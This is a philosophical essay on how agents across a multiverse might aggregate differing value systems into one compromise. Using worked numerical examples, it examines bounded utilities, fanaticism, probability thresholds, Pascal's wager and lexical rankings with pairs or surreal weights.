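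If the life-counters and the Riemann party have equal weights, no gamble on lives can then outweigh a certain proof, however large the prize. Even a trillion lives for certain cannot outweigh it, because they count for less than 1. If the life-counters' weight is 2, lives can outweigh a certain proof only when their probability is above one half.

### A bounded party and a bound imposed on a party

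Some parties already have bounded utilities. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, distinguishes two ways this can happen. A party may think that value has a limit, so that beyond some point further happy lives make the world hardly any better. Or it may think that value has no limit, but choose between gambles by maximizing the expectation of a bounded function of value.

The parties can compromise without settling which is true, because a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function represents only preferences over gambles. If a party thinks every life is equally valuable but chooses gambles by the expectation of u/(1 + u), where u is the number of lives, then u/(1 + u) is its utility function and goes into the sum unchanged. Harsanyi's theorem applies without any party overruling another.

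A party that counts lives ranks options by the expected number of lives, so it prefers a 1 per cent chance of 1,000 lives (10 expected lives) to one life for certain. If a compromise bounds this party's utility by transforming n lives into n/(n + 1), the sure life scores 0.5 and the gamble scores 0.01 × 1,000/1,001, just under 0.01, so the compromise chooses the sure life. When all the other parties are indifferent, the compromise therefore rejects an option that one party prefers and nobody opposes. That violates ex ante Pareto, the condition from which Harsanyi derived the weighted sum.

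The same thing can happen when nobody is indifferent. Suppose we add a party that counts works of art and transform its utility too. One option gives one life and one work of art for certain, and the other gives a 1 per cent chance of a thousand of each. Both parties prefer the gamble, but the transformed sum is 1 for the sure option and about 0.02 for the gamble, so the compromise chooses the sure option.

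Choosing a different bounded function wouldn't help, because any such function reverses some of the party's preferences. Let f be any increasing function with f(0) = 0 that never exceeds some limit M, and let p be a probability so small that p × M is less than f(1). Suppose a gamble gives the party more than 1/p lives with probability p and nothing otherwise. The party expects more than one life from the gamble, so it prefers the gamble to one sure life. But after the transformation, the gamble is worth at most p × M, which is less than the sure life's f(1).

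One can choose only where the disagreement begins. An agent who uses the function u/(c + u) with c at one million agrees with the life-counters in preferring a 1 per cent chance of 1,000 lives to one life for certain, but disagrees with them by preferring a million lives for certain to a 1 per cent chance of a billion. When the number of lives is far below c, the function is close to a straight line with slope 1/c, so the bound does little more than give each life a weight of one-millionth.

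Utilities below zero also need a lower bound. The function u/(1 + |u|) provides one, but it makes the compromise risk-seeking over losses. A party that wants to minimise the expected number of miserable lives prefers one for certain to a 1 per cent chance of a thousand, since the gamble produces ten in expectation. The compromise favours the gamble because its expected bounded utility is about −0.01, compared with −0.5 for the certain life.

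### A bound on each universe

With many universes, one can apply f to each universe's value and add the results, or add the values first and apply f to the total.

Bounding the value of each universe keeps utilities additively separable and prevents fanaticism about how much one universe contains. But the party's total utility still grows with the number of universes, so the compromise remains fanatical about how many universes an act affects. It would sacrifice one flourishing universe for a 10⁻²⁰ chance of making slightly more than 10²⁰ universes flourish.

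A local bound also misrepresents the life-counters' preferences between certain outcomes, where attitudes to risk are irrelevant. Adding a thousand lives to one empty universe raises the transformed sum by 0.999, while adding one life to each of two empty universes raises it by 1. The compromise therefore ranks the two lives above the thousand.

Even the definition of a universe matters. Two lives add 2/3 if they are in the same universe, but 1 if they are in separate universes. If physicists decided that two remote regions were really one universe, the compromise would have to value those regions differently.

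Russell considers a two-part version, in which an outcome's utility is the sum of a bounded "near" utility and a bounded "far" one. This satisfies a principle he calls Separability, on which the choice between two prospects for one part of the world never depends on the prospect for the other part. But it violates a principle he calls Compensation, on which improving things enough far away can always make up for losing something good nearby. Once the far utility is close to its upper bound, no number of happy lives added far away makes up for a large loss nearby. Someone who values love or knowledge in particular places might accept that, but the life-counters have no reason to, because they don't care where anyone lives.

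### A bound on the multiverse as a whole

Applying f to the grand total preserves the party's ranking of sure outcomes, because f(u) rises whenever u does. A thousand lives are still better than two, wherever they are. But the resulting utility function doesn't fit Treutlein's additively separable model, because how much an extra life adds depends on how many lives the rest of the multiverse contains.

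Bounding the life-counters' utility with f also makes the compromise treat them as almost satisfied, although they value each further life as much as the first. Suppose the multiverse already contains a million happy lives. One more raises f by 1/(1,000,001 × 1,000,002), or about 10⁻¹². All the lives anyone could ever add would raise it by less than 10⁻⁶ in total. With equal weights, the compromise would therefore pass up any number of further lives to make a proof of the Riemann hypothesis two in a million more likely.

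Correlated action changes this only slightly. If agents everywhere doubled the number of lives to two million, f would rise by about 5 × 10⁻⁷. If the total is already infinite, f is at its limit and nothing anyone does for the party changes it. If infinite amounts of good and bad make the total undefined, f can't be applied to it.

One could set c near the expected total to leave room on the scale. If c and the total are both one million, an extra life adds 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, and half of the scale is unused. But the agents would have to agree beforehand on a total that none of them can observe.

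They also need to agree on the total number of lives when they act. If c is 1, an agent who thinks the multiverse holds a million lives values each further life at about 10⁻¹², and an agent who thinks it holds ten million values each at about 10⁻¹⁴. Both use the same compromise function, but they make small decisions as though their weights differed by a factor of a hundred. Differences in belief therefore bring back the inefficiency that common weights were meant to prevent.

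The background also changes how the compromise treats risk. In an otherwise empty multiverse, the compromise preferred one sure life to a 1 per cent chance of 1,000. Against a background of a million lives, the sure life adds about 10⁻¹² and the gamble about 10⁻¹¹, so the compromise now prefers the gamble, as the life-counters do. This is because a smooth curve is nearly straight over any short stretch, and one agent can change only a tiny part of a multiverse's total. The Pareto failure therefore mostly disappears for ordinary stakes. The compromise then ranks the life-counters' gambles as they do, but gives those choices very little weight.

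### The devil's offers

If having unbounded values were irrational, the compromise could treat bounding them as correcting a mistake. Philosophers have recently debated whether it is, and so far they have found serious problems with both bounded and unbounded views.

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person to whom God has given a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade looks good, because it multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by only a tenth of one per cent. But after 50,000 trades, the person holds a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and dies that night.

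Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if it implies that she should have taken all the trades, which is nearly the same thing as being fanatical. On a timid theory, she may at some point refuse a trade, however large the new prize, to avoid a slight loss of probability. The third option is to deny that "better than" is transitive, so that each deal is better than the last but the final one isn't better than the first. These are the only options because finitely many slight reductions will bring a probability down from 1 to as near zero as one likes. If each reduction is worth accepting for some prize and betterness is transitive, recklessness follows.

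The function f gives a timid theory. Here are the first few deals, valued both by expected years and by the expectation of f.

| Trades made | Years offered | Probability | Expected years | Expectation of f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5000 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 | 9.99 | 0.9082 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 | 99.8 | 0.9881 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.997 | 997 | 0.9960 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.996 | 9,960 | 0.9959 |

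Someone who maximizes f stops after the third trade. She would refuse the fourth even if it offered a trillion years, because its probability, 0.996006, is slightly below the 0.996007 that the third deal is worth to her.

A compromise that maximizes a single function must rank outcomes transitively, because the ordering of numbers is transitive, so it has to be either timid or reckless about lives. Beckstead and Thomas show that, for an expected value maximizer, being reckless is equivalent to having no upper limit on the value of finite payoffs. They find both timidity and recklessness implausible for many kinds of goods. They are especially sceptical of a lower limit on value, because further years of a bad life don't seem to become less bad. A party that cares about suffering would object to a lower limit for the same reason.

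Reckless theories also have a problem with infinite payoffs. Beckstead and Thomas argue that such theories rank any chance of an infinite payoff, however tiny, above any guaranteed finite one. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* (2022) starts with such a choice, between saving one life for certain and funding speculative research that has a tiny probability of bringing infinitely many blissful lives into existence.

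Wilkinson thinks rejecting fanaticism is worse than accepting it. Anyone who rejects it must give up either transitivity or a weak principle about trading probability against value. They must also either judge pairs of gambles with the same structure differently or be absurdly sensitive to small differences in probability. Wilkinson's remaining objections concern distant events and are the most relevant to a multiverse.

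### Choices that depend on distant places

Beckstead and Thomas argue that on a timid theory, events in remote regions of space and time can dramatically affect which act is best, even when nobody here can influence those events. Russell sets out the argument with a local choice and a distant galaxy whose outcomes depend on the same uncertainty. The version below adds numbers and applies f to the total number of lives.

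| | Probability 99.8% | Probability 0.2% | Expectation of f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option X, here | 1,000,000 lives | 0 | 0.998 |
| Option Y, here | 0 | 1,000 lives | 0.002 |
| The distant galaxy | 1,000 lives | 0 | |
| X plus the galaxy | 1,001,000 lives | 0 | 0.998 |
| Y plus the galaxy | 1,000 lives | 1,000 lives | 0.999 |

Considered alone, X is far better, because it offers a near-certainty of a million lives, while Y offers a very slim chance of a thousand. But suppose the distant galaxy, which the agent will never affect, gets its thousand lives in exactly the cases where X succeeds. Choosing Y then guarantees that somebody will exist somewhere, and f assigns a higher value to that guarantee than to the near-certainty of a thousand times as many people, so the agent should choose Y.

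Someone who finds this absurd can accept Separability, but then X must still be better with the galaxy included. They must therefore prefer a slightly smaller chance of many more lives to a guaranteed thousand. Repeating this reasoning often enough leads to fanaticism, as the devil's trades did.

Russell replies that Separability can't be true in general if only the number of lives matters. His proof adapts the construction behind Goodsell's case of Ann and Bob. Two lotteries that are each slightly worse than a St Petersburg game whose prizes are happy lives can be correlated so that together they always create exactly as many lives as two copies of the game. Separability implies that the two copies are better, even though the number of lives is the same whatever happens.

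One can restrict Separability to gambles with finitely many outcomes. The restricted principle is consistent and strong enough for the argument that leads to fanaticism. But Russell suspects that any reason to believe it is equally a reason to believe the general principle, which is false. He leaves the question open.

Bounding the multiverse-wide total also makes the compromise's choices depend on known facts about distant places. A background of a million lives was enough to change its choice between the sure life and the gamble. Philosophers have long made the same objection to average utilitarianism, since it would be very strange if the choice between two policies depended on whether an extra million people had thrived in ancient Egypt.

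This is less strange than it sounds for a multiverse compromise, because the parties already can't treat distant events as irrelevant to what they should do. They care about what happens in other universes, and those who cooperate take their own choices as evidence about agents there. But their choices would also depend on the lives in the background, most of which presumably have nothing to do with anyone's cooperation.

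Russell describes a utility function, −2⁻ⁿ, that avoids the Egyptian problem. Here n is the number of happy lives, and the function's values lie between −1 and 0. Adding 100 lives elsewhere multiplies the expected utility of every gamble by 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the ranking of gambles doesn't change. A party acting alone could therefore use this function and ignore ancient Egypt. In a compromise, though, the same factor shrinks the party's stakes relative to the others', so a background of 100 lives cuts its effective weight to about 10⁻³⁰ of what it was.

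Another problem is that the function has no lower bound. If miserable lives outnumber happy ones by 100, its value is −2¹⁰⁰, and it keeps falling as the gap grows. An arbitrarily small risk of enough misery therefore outweighs any fixed loss. Russell proves more generally that one has to be fanatical about gains or about losses, given a finite sure-thing principle, the assumption that known background facts don't matter, and some further assumptions.

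Wilkinson's last argument concerns what one would learn by investigating. Suppose a theory does not rank some risky gamble above a safe one, and that known facts about the past can't change this. Russell explains that one can then construct an uncertain background, independent of both options, against which the risky gamble has at least as good a chance of reaching every level of total value and a better chance of reaching some. Wilkinson's example is life in the ancient Indus Valley, about which archaeologists know relatively little. The theory has to recommend the risky gamble now, even though it would no longer do so after any discovery an archaeologist might make.

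That does look bad for the opponents of fanaticism, given the principle that an option is not better now if no answer to some question would make it better. But Russell shows that fanatics also violate this principle, as Lin did with her two St Petersburg tickets. Bounded expected utility satisfies it. Russell ends up with no view he is prepared to endorse, and says that "every consistent view is strange".

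Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, argues that some of the arguments for fanaticism are problems only for the less plausible moderate views, and that the rest are problems for fanaticism too. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, argues that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most comprehensive forms of fanaticism and its opposite. If that is right, the life-counters may have to bend somewhere, but the other parties can't claim that reason requires them to bend where f does.

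### Ignoring small probabilities

A compromise could leave utilities unchanged and treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested something like this for the St Petersburg game, and Beckstead and Thomas name Nicholas Smith (2014) and Bradley Monton (2019) as recent advocates. With a threshold of one in a million, a St Petersburg game with happy lives as prizes is worth 19 lives, because each outcome from the twentieth toss onward has a probability below the threshold. Under the same threshold, a 10⁻²⁰ chance of any number of lives, even an infinite number, is worth nothing.

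Like a bound, the threshold overrides the life-counters' preferences. If the other parties are indifferent, refusing a gamble that the life-counters want violates ex ante Pareto for the same reason as before. The threshold also creates the kind of sensitivity to small differences that Wilkinson objects to. If it is set at one in a million, a one-in-a-million chance of 10¹² lives counts as a million lives, but a slightly smaller chance counts as none.

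Another problem with a crude threshold is that one can describe almost any prospect as many improbable outcomes. In a lottery with ten million equally likely tickets, each saving a different number of people from one to ten million, every outcome has a probability of one in ten million. Ignoring them all would mean ignoring a lottery that is certain to save someone. A more careful rule ignores only the very best and very worst outcomes, up to a total probability of one in a million.

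Petra Kosonen objects that even careful versions of ignoring small probabilities leave an agent open to a money pump, a series of trades that leaves her worse off than if she had made none. Suppose she holds a ticket that, if a coin lands heads, gives a 1.5-in-a-million chance of creating a billion lives. Before the toss, the overall chance is 0.75 in a million, which is below her threshold, so she counts the ticket as worthless and pays a small fee to swap it for one that creates a single life if the coin lands heads. If it does land heads, the first ticket's chance rises above the threshold and the ticket is worth 1,500 lives to her, so she pays another fee to get it back. If the coin lands tails, both tickets are worthless and she has still lost the first fee. She might avoid the loss by foreseeing the second trade or by committing herself beforehand, but then the threshold alone no longer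 determines her choices.

A threshold also does not prevent fanatical trades when the probabilities involved are ordinary. An act that raises the chance of 10²⁰ lives from 50 per cent to 50.0000001 per cent involves no improbable outcome, yet it adds 10¹¹ lives in expectation, which can still outweigh everything the other parties hoped to gain. Correlated agents often consider such small changes in probability, since each one's cooperation makes the others slightly more likely to cooperate.

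### Long shots in a great many universes

Correlation creates a more basic difficulty. Suppose 10³⁰ agents in separate universes make the same choice, and each can give up one certain life for a 10⁻²⁰ chance of creating 10²⁵ lives. An agent who considers only her own universe will almost surely get nothing. But if the gambles are independent, about 10³⁰ × 10⁻²⁰ = 10¹⁰ of them will succeed. The standard deviation is about 10⁵, so the number of successes is almost certain to be within 10⁶ of 10¹⁰.

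The policy costs 10³⁰ lives and produces about 10³⁵. There is nothing improbable about its success, and a threshold that looks at the policy as a whole lets it through. A threshold that looks at one universe at a time rejects it. The two kinds of bound disagree as well:

- If f applies to each universe, the sure lives count for 0.5 × 10³⁰ and the successful gambles for about 10¹⁰. The compromise rejects a policy that is practically certain to create a hundred thousand times as many lives.
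- If f applies to the multiverse-wide total, the compromise accepts the policy, but only by a margin of about 10⁻³⁰.

A causal decision theorist can say that only her own universe is at issue, but it is hard to see how a multiverse cooperator could. She cooperates because her choice is evidence about what very many others choose, so she can't count those others when they return her help and then leave them out when she assesses a gamble. The argument still holds if the correlation is imperfect, though the figures change. If her choice raises each of the others' probability of gambling by one percentage point, she can expect 10²⁸ additional gambles and 10⁸ additional successes.

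A large number of universes doesn't make every long shot likely to succeed somewhere. With 10³⁰ universes and a success probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ in each, the chance that even one gamble succeeds is about 10⁻¹⁰, which a probability threshold could again exclude. Fanaticism allows arbitrarily small probabilities, so the old objection still applies to some gambles in any finite multiverse, though not in an infinite multiverse with infinitely many independent gambles.

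All this requires the agents' chances of success to be independent, which may be rare in the cases that matter. If the gamble works only when a certain physical theory is true, and the theory holds either everywhere or nowhere, the 10³⁰ agents succeed or fail together. The expected number of successes is still 10¹⁰, but there will probably be none. Partial dependence has a similar effect. Suppose the theory has a probability of 10⁻¹⁵, and each attempt has an independent chance of 10⁻⁵ if the theory is true. Each agent's overall chance is still 10⁻²⁰, but the policy has a 10⁻¹⁵ chance of producing about 10²⁵ successes and otherwise produces none.

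So a threshold should apply to whatever the universes have in common. This probably covers many of the tiny probabilities that worry people. Nobody has observed 10²⁰ trials of anything like the gambles in question, so an estimate of 10⁻²⁰ usually reflects doubt about a theory. Agents everywhere may share that doubt.

### What physics allows

David Manheim and Anders Sandberg argue, in *What is the Upper Limit of Value?* (2021), that unless current physics is wrong in fairly fundamental ways, the value our decisions can affect has a finite limit. Such a limit is attractive because it leaves everyone's preferences unchanged. Since no outcomes exist beyond a certain size, the life-counters can go on valuing each life equally, and the compromise can add up their utility as it is without a Pareto failure.

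The limit is likely to be very high. Russell quotes Bostrom's estimate that the Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, could contain 10²³ biological humans. If that were the maximum and the life-counters and the Riemann party had equal weights, a certain proof would still lose to any chance greater than one in 10²³ of reaching the maximum. A physical limit rules out infinite expectations from a single universe, but it still allows nearly all the trades that made people worry about fanaticism.

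The appeal to physical limits also works only for agents who are certain of those limits. If an agent gives a probability of one in a billion to the idea that physics is wrong and 10⁴⁰ lives are possible, that possibility alone contributes up to 10³¹ expected lives, a hundred million times the supposed maximum. The agent could set the probability at zero or ignore it for being small, but it would then be relying on the threshold, which brings back its difficulties. Agents in many universes also share the possibility that physics is wrong, so their large number does not turn it into a near-certainty.

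A limit on what one agent can physically bring about applies to each universe separately. For correlated agents, this limit is multiplied by their number, so 10³⁰ of them could together be responsible for up to 10⁵³ lives, and infinitely many for an infinite number. On some multiverse theories, the laws of physics vary between universes, and a calculation from our own laws gives no maximum for agents who live under different ones.

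## Parties that rank some goods infinitely above others

A physical limit on the number of lives doesn't help with a party for which one case of torture outweighs any number of headaches, because its values cause trouble even when few people are involved. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering, many authors have defended lexical views like this, such as the view that a full day of the most extreme suffering is worse than any number of mild headaches. Some also think no amount of happiness in other lives could make up for suffering that severe.

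The usual objection is the sequence argument. It uses a series of bads running from extreme torment to a mild headache, with only a slight difference between neighbours. Enough of each bad seems worse than a given amount of the slightly more severe one before it, so if "worse than" is transitive, enough headaches are worse than the torment. The devil's offers had the same structure, with probabilities in place of pains. *Lexical views without abrupt breaks* (2020), from the same group, gives examples of lexical views that escape some of these objections. A compromise may have to deal with lexical parties even if the objections succeed, since agents can hold values that others think mistaken.

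### Pascal's wager

Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician, held that salvation is infinitely better than any earthly good, and concluded that everyone should live in a way that fosters belief in God. In modern terms, anyone who gives God's existence a positive probability p gets an expected utility of

p × ∞ + (1 − p) × (a finite number) = ∞

by wagering for God, and only a finite expected utility by wagering against.

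Hájek (2003) argues in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager* that Pascal's conclusion doesn't follow even if all the premises are true, whereas critics usually attack the premises. Wagering for God only if a coin lands heads has the same expected utility as wagering for God outright, because half of infinity is still infinity. The same is true of wagering for God only if a die lands six, or only if a particular lottery ticket wins. Even someone who ignores the question and goes for a beer has some chance of ending up a believer, so every act has the same infinite expected utility.

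A compromise that gives one party's supreme good a utility of ∞ has the same problem, much as it did with a St Petersburg game. If another party gives torture a utility of −∞, and every act carries some chance of both salvation and torture, the sum is undefined for every act. (The examples below that carry no author's name are illustrative.)

George Schlesinger proposed breaking the ties by choosing whichever act makes the prize most probable. Hájek finds this plausible at first sight, but points out that Pascal's argument contains no such principle. In a compromise, this rule would let the party with the infinite good decide nearly everything, since two acts rarely give that good exactly the same probability.

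### Pairs of numbers

One of Hájek's own repairs replaces the single utility with a pair of numbers (a, b), which he calls heavenly and earthly value. The act with the higher a is better, and b matters only when the acts have the same a. An act that gives salvation a probability of 0.5 therefore beats one that gives it a probability of 0.4, whatever their earthly values, and tossing a coin to decide whether to wager is worse than wagering outright.

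Pairs like this have a basis in a theorem that Melvin Hausner published in 1954 and that *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) restates. The theorem covers preferences that meet all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions other than continuity. A list of expected utilities, compared item by item from the first, can always represent such preferences. If the list has only one item, the preferences are continuous and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies.

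The first number in the pair, a, can be easier to normalize than an unbounded utility. Pascal wrote that those who gain salvation gain everything, so Hájek counts salvation as one unit of heavenly value, the most anyone can have. A probability p of salvation is then worth p units, so a always lies between 0 and 1. Parties that value every life equally and finitely have no such maximum, so they are harder to include under range normalization than a party with an infinitely valuable good.

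This advantage disappears if the supreme good comes in unlimited amounts. If a party wants as few people as possible to be tortured, and cares about headaches only as a tie-breaker, its first number has no lower limit. Any positive weight on that number makes the compromise fanatical about torture, just as a weight on happy lives made it fanatical about lives. The party could instead care about the expected share of universes without torture, which lies between 0 and 1 and which correlated agents can change. The probability that nobody is tortured anywhere is a worse candidate, because in a large multiverse it is presumably close to zero whatever anyone does. In an infinite multiverse, however, the expected share would depend on the order in which the universes are counted, as averages did.

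The anti-torture party's utility is the pair (a, b), where a is the expected share of universes without torture and b is minus the expected number of headaches per universe. The Riemann party's utility, u, is the probability of a proof or disproof.

### A single real number must ignore the lesser good

The compromise functions considered so far use real-valued utilities, so to include the anti-torture party we need a function that turns each pair into a real number. This function should be linear, so that the value of a gamble is the expected value of its outcomes, and it should never give a better pair a lower number.

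Suppose the function is ka + mb. Raising b by 1 while a stays the same is an improvement, so m can't be negative. Raising a by any amount p above zero is also an improvement, even if b falls by 1, so kp − m can't be negative. Since kp approaches zero as p shrinks, m can't be positive. Therefore m = 0, and the function is a multiple of a.

If we give the Riemann party a weight of 1, the compromise function is therefore u + ka. It trades torture against a proof at a finite rate and ignores headaches. Oesterheld's suggestion to drop everything below the top item has this effect. The function satisfies the basic form of ex ante Pareto but not the stricter form, because if two options have the same a and u, the anti-torture party prefers the one with fewer headaches, while the compromise is indifferent.

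A large enough finite number can imitate a lexical ranking if there is a smallest probability to worry about. In another of his repairs, Hájek assumes that only finitely many people will ever give God's existence a positive probability that isn't infinitely small. One of their probabilities is then the lowest, and he makes the finite utility of salvation high enough to win even at that probability. For the anti-torture party, suppose that any two options that differ in a differ by at least one in a million, and that no two options differ in b by more than a billion headaches. Then ka + b ranks options exactly as the party does if k is above 10¹⁵. In an infinite multiverse, there may be no smallest difference in a, and then no k is large enough.

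### Two compromises with tiers

The compromise can keep track of headaches if its own values are pairs. Here are two ways of building them, where k is any positive number:

- (u + ka, b) first compares the sum of the proof's probability and k times the torture-free share, and uses headaches only to break ties.
- (a, u + kb) first compares the torture-free share, and uses the proof and headaches together to break ties.

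Both compromises satisfy strict Pareto. If neither party objects to a change and at least one welcomes it, then neither u nor a has fallen. In the first compromise, if u or a has risen, so has the first number. If both are unchanged, b must have risen, and so has the second number. In the second compromise, a rise in a is enough to make the change an improvement. If a is unchanged, then neither u nor b has fallen and at least one has risen, so the second number has risen.

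The two differ greatly in who controls the outcome. Suppose the agents who hold anti-torture values can together raise a by 0.01 or u by 0.10, and the agents who hold the Riemann party's values can raise u by 0.01 or a by 0.10. If these effects add up, there are four possible policies:

| Policy | Rise in a (torture-free share) | Rise in u (chance of a proof) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone works for their own values | 0.01 | 0.01 |
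| Each group works for the other's values | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Everyone works against torture | 0.11 | 0 |
| Everyone works on the proof | 0 | 0.11 |

If k is between 0.1 and 10, the first compromise selects the exchange, and both parties get ten times what they would get alone. Under the second compromise, everyone works against torture whatever k is, so the Riemann party gets nothing and is worse off than if it had never joined.

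A party that ranks one good infinitely above everything else can gain, by its own standards, from a compromise that doesn't rank it that way. The anti-torture party ranks outcomes first by the total torture-free share, which rises by 0.10 under the exchange instead of 0.01. The party may still find the first compromise repugnant, because with k = 1 it would let torture into one universe in a hundred to make a proof 2 percentage points more likely.

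The Pareto condition doesn't settle which compromise is better, because it applies only when the parties agree. The second compromise arguably respects the values of the party that refuses any extra torture for a proof more faithfully, since it never allows that trade. But the Riemann party has values too, and it would never accept a less likely proof for any reduction in torture. It is willing to trade small chances of a proof against large ones, but that doesn't imply that it would trade them against something it doesn't care about.

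### Infinite utilities and infinitesimal weights

Hájek also considers John Conway's surreal numbers, which, like Ord's hyperreals, include infinite numbers such as ω. If salvation is worth ω, a one-in-six chance of it is worth ω/6, which is less than ω/2, so the coin-tosser's plan no longer ties with Pascal's.

The anti-torture party's pair (a, b) becomes the single number ωa + b. The compromise can multiply this by a weight and add u, as in an ordinary weighted sum, except that the weight itself may be infinite or infinitely small. The weight then determines which comparison comes first:

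| Weight of the anti-torture party | Compared first | Compared second | Compared third |
|---|---|---|---|
| k/ω² | u | a | b |
| k/ω | u + ka | b | |
| k/√ω | a | u | b |
| k | a | u + kb | |
| kω | a | b | u |

In the second row, for example, the sum is u + (k/ω)(ωa + b) = u + ka + kb/ω. The last term is infinitely small, so it matters only when u + ka is tied. All five rankings satisfy strict Pareto. If the anti-torture party's weight is positive and not infinitely small, that party decides every comparison in which a is not exactly tied. Both parties influence the first comparison only if the weight is infinitely small and of order 1/ω.

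An infinitely small weight need not slight the party that receives it, because the size of the infinity is a choice of scale, like the choice between u and 100u for an ordinary party. The party's preferences don't determine whether torture is worth ω or ω², since ωa + b and ω²a + b rank all pairs of real numbers in the same way. If we used ω² instead of ω, a weight of k/ω would produce the ranking in the third row, and sharing control would require a weight of k/ω². A party therefore can't claim more influence by assigning its good a larger infinite utility.

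### Harsanyi's theorem without continuity

Harsanyi's argument for a weighted sum assumed that every party has a real-valued utility function, which lexical parties lack. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019), in *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*, prove a much more general version of his result. They drop continuity and allow infinitely many parties, who may be unable to compare some gambles, but they keep transitivity and strong independence, the condition about mixing a third gamble into both sides of a comparison.

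Their utilities are members of a partially ordered vector space, a collection of values that one can add, multiply by real numbers and at least sometimes compare. Adding the same value to both sides of a comparison, or multiplying both sides by the same positive number, doesn't change the result. Ordered pairs are one example. McCarthy and colleagues also describe someone who cares about fame, love and money. She can't say whether one unit of fame is better than one of love, but she prefers two units of either to one of the other, and money matters only as a tie-breaker.

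The theorem assumes ex ante Pareto and strict Pareto. It also assumes that if one party can't compare P and Q, and all the others find P at least as good as Q, the compromise doesn't rank P at least as high as Q.

Given these conditions, we can represent all the parties and the compromise in a common space, so that with finitely many parties the compromise's value for any gamble is the sum of the parties' values. With infinitely many parties, a linear rule replaces the sum and matches ordinary addition for any finite group of parties. This helps somewhat with Treutlein's worry that there may be a continuum of value systems, although the theorem doesn't identify the rule.

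The role of the weights depends on how one states the result. In one version, they are absorbed into the utilities, as they can be in Harsanyi's theorem if we replace each uᵢ with λᵢuᵢ. In the other, each weight is a linear map that takes a party's values into the common space and preserves their order. For an ordinary party and a real-valued compromise, this map multiplies by a positive number. When the common space consists of pairs, the map also chooses a position. The compromise (u + ka, b) puts the Riemann party's utility u first, as (u, 0), and maps the other party's pair (a, b) to (ka, b). The compromise (a, u + kb) puts u second, as (0, u), and maps (a, b) to (a, kb). The theorem permits both, so adding utilities remains justified, but the parties have to settle which position u takes as well as how much each party counts.

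McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020) obtain a unique ranking in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* by starting from a single ordering that already compares the welfare of different people. A multiverse compromise would need a similar ordering across value systems. The anti-torture party and the Riemann party would have to agree on how much torture is as bad as a missing proof, which is what they disagree about.

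The 2019 theorem also covers gambles with infinitely many outcomes if preferences over them satisfy strong independence. But it adds up the parties' values for whole gambles rather than for individual outcomes, so it removes the obstacle to including lexical parties without resolving Goodsell's paradox about Ann and Bob.

### When the parties must form their own probabilities

Harsanyi's framework takes probabilities as given, but agents in different universes have to form their own. McCarthy and colleagues note that letting people differ in both beliefs and values is well known to produce impossibility results. One theorem makes this limit precise, including for lexical values. It assumes finitely many possible states of the world, a sufficiently rich set of options, and statewise dominance, meaning that an option whose outcome is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall.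 It doesn't require continuous preferences or any particular structure on outcomes.

Under these assumptions, a compromise satisfies both Pareto and statewise dominance exactly when all the parties maximize expected utility with the same beliefs and the compromise utility is the sum of their utilities, which again include the weights. If an anti-torture agent and a Riemann agent disagree about how likely a physical theory is, no compromise between them can satisfy both conditions, however they rank torture and proofs.

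The utilities in this theorem belong to an ordered group, where one can add, subtract and compare values but not necessarily multiply them by real numbers. The theorem replaces multiplication by a probability with a reversible operation on values that preserves addition and order. With pairs, such an operation could turn (a, b) into (a/2, b/3), giving an event probability 1/2 for torture and 1/3 for headaches. With hyperreal utilities, it could multiply every value by an infinitely small number, giving an event an infinitesimal probability.

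The effect of an infinitesimal probability on Pascal's wager depends on how we represent the value of salvation. If salvation is worth ω and has probability 1/ω, its expected value is 1, so an ordinary good can outweigh that chance. Hájek points out that if we instead represent utilities as ordered pairs, with salvation compared first, even an infinitesimal chance of salvation beats any earthly good. Anyone designing a compromise that includes Pascal's party must therefore know both which good the party considers supreme and whether it would give up everything else for an infinitesimal chance of that good.

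### Different supreme goods

Denis Diderot objected to Pascal that there may be more than one God to consider. A compromise faces a similar problem if two parties each rank a different good infinitely above everything else. Suppose a second lexical party has the pair (c, d), where c is the probability of its own supreme good, such as salvation.

The parties could maximize (a + kc, b + md), with k and m positive. This ranking satisfies strict Pareto for the same reason as the first compromise with the Riemann party. The policies in the table above also apply to these two parties if we read the last column as the rise in c. The weight of the second party is now k, and when it is between 0.1 and 10, the groups again work for each other's values and both supreme goods become more likely. Range normalization would set k at 1, since a and c both run from 0 to 1.

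A ranking such as (a, c, b + md) also satisfies strict Pareto, but it makes the first party decisive and has everyone work against torture. The second party could demand the reverse order with as much justification. Each party's claim that its good is infinitely important gives only its own members a reason to put that good first. Neither party would accept the lower place if it could do better alone, so only rankings that put both supreme goods on the same level are likely to attract both parties.

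Lexical parties gain from trade because agents differ in what they can do, as in Alice and Bob's case. An infinite ranking doesn't affect those differences. If saving someone from torture always made salvation less likely by the same amount, and nobody had a comparative advantage in producing either good, the parties would have nothing to exchange, even though their supreme goods trade off at a finite rate.

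### Leaving some comparisons open

Parties that can't agree on k might adopt an incomplete ranking, which compares options only where there is enough agreement. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura 2026) models each party as having a set of utility functions. A party finds P at least as good as Q only if every function in its set ranks P at least as high as Q. The compromise has its own set and works the same way.

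With two lexical parties, a compromise could use every function a + kc with k between 0.1 and 10. All of these rank the exchange at least as high as the other three policies, so the parties needn't settle on an exact rate. If they allow every positive k, the exchange still beats having everyone work for their own values, because both parties prefer it. But the compromise no longer ranks it against having everyone work against torture or having everyone work for salvation.

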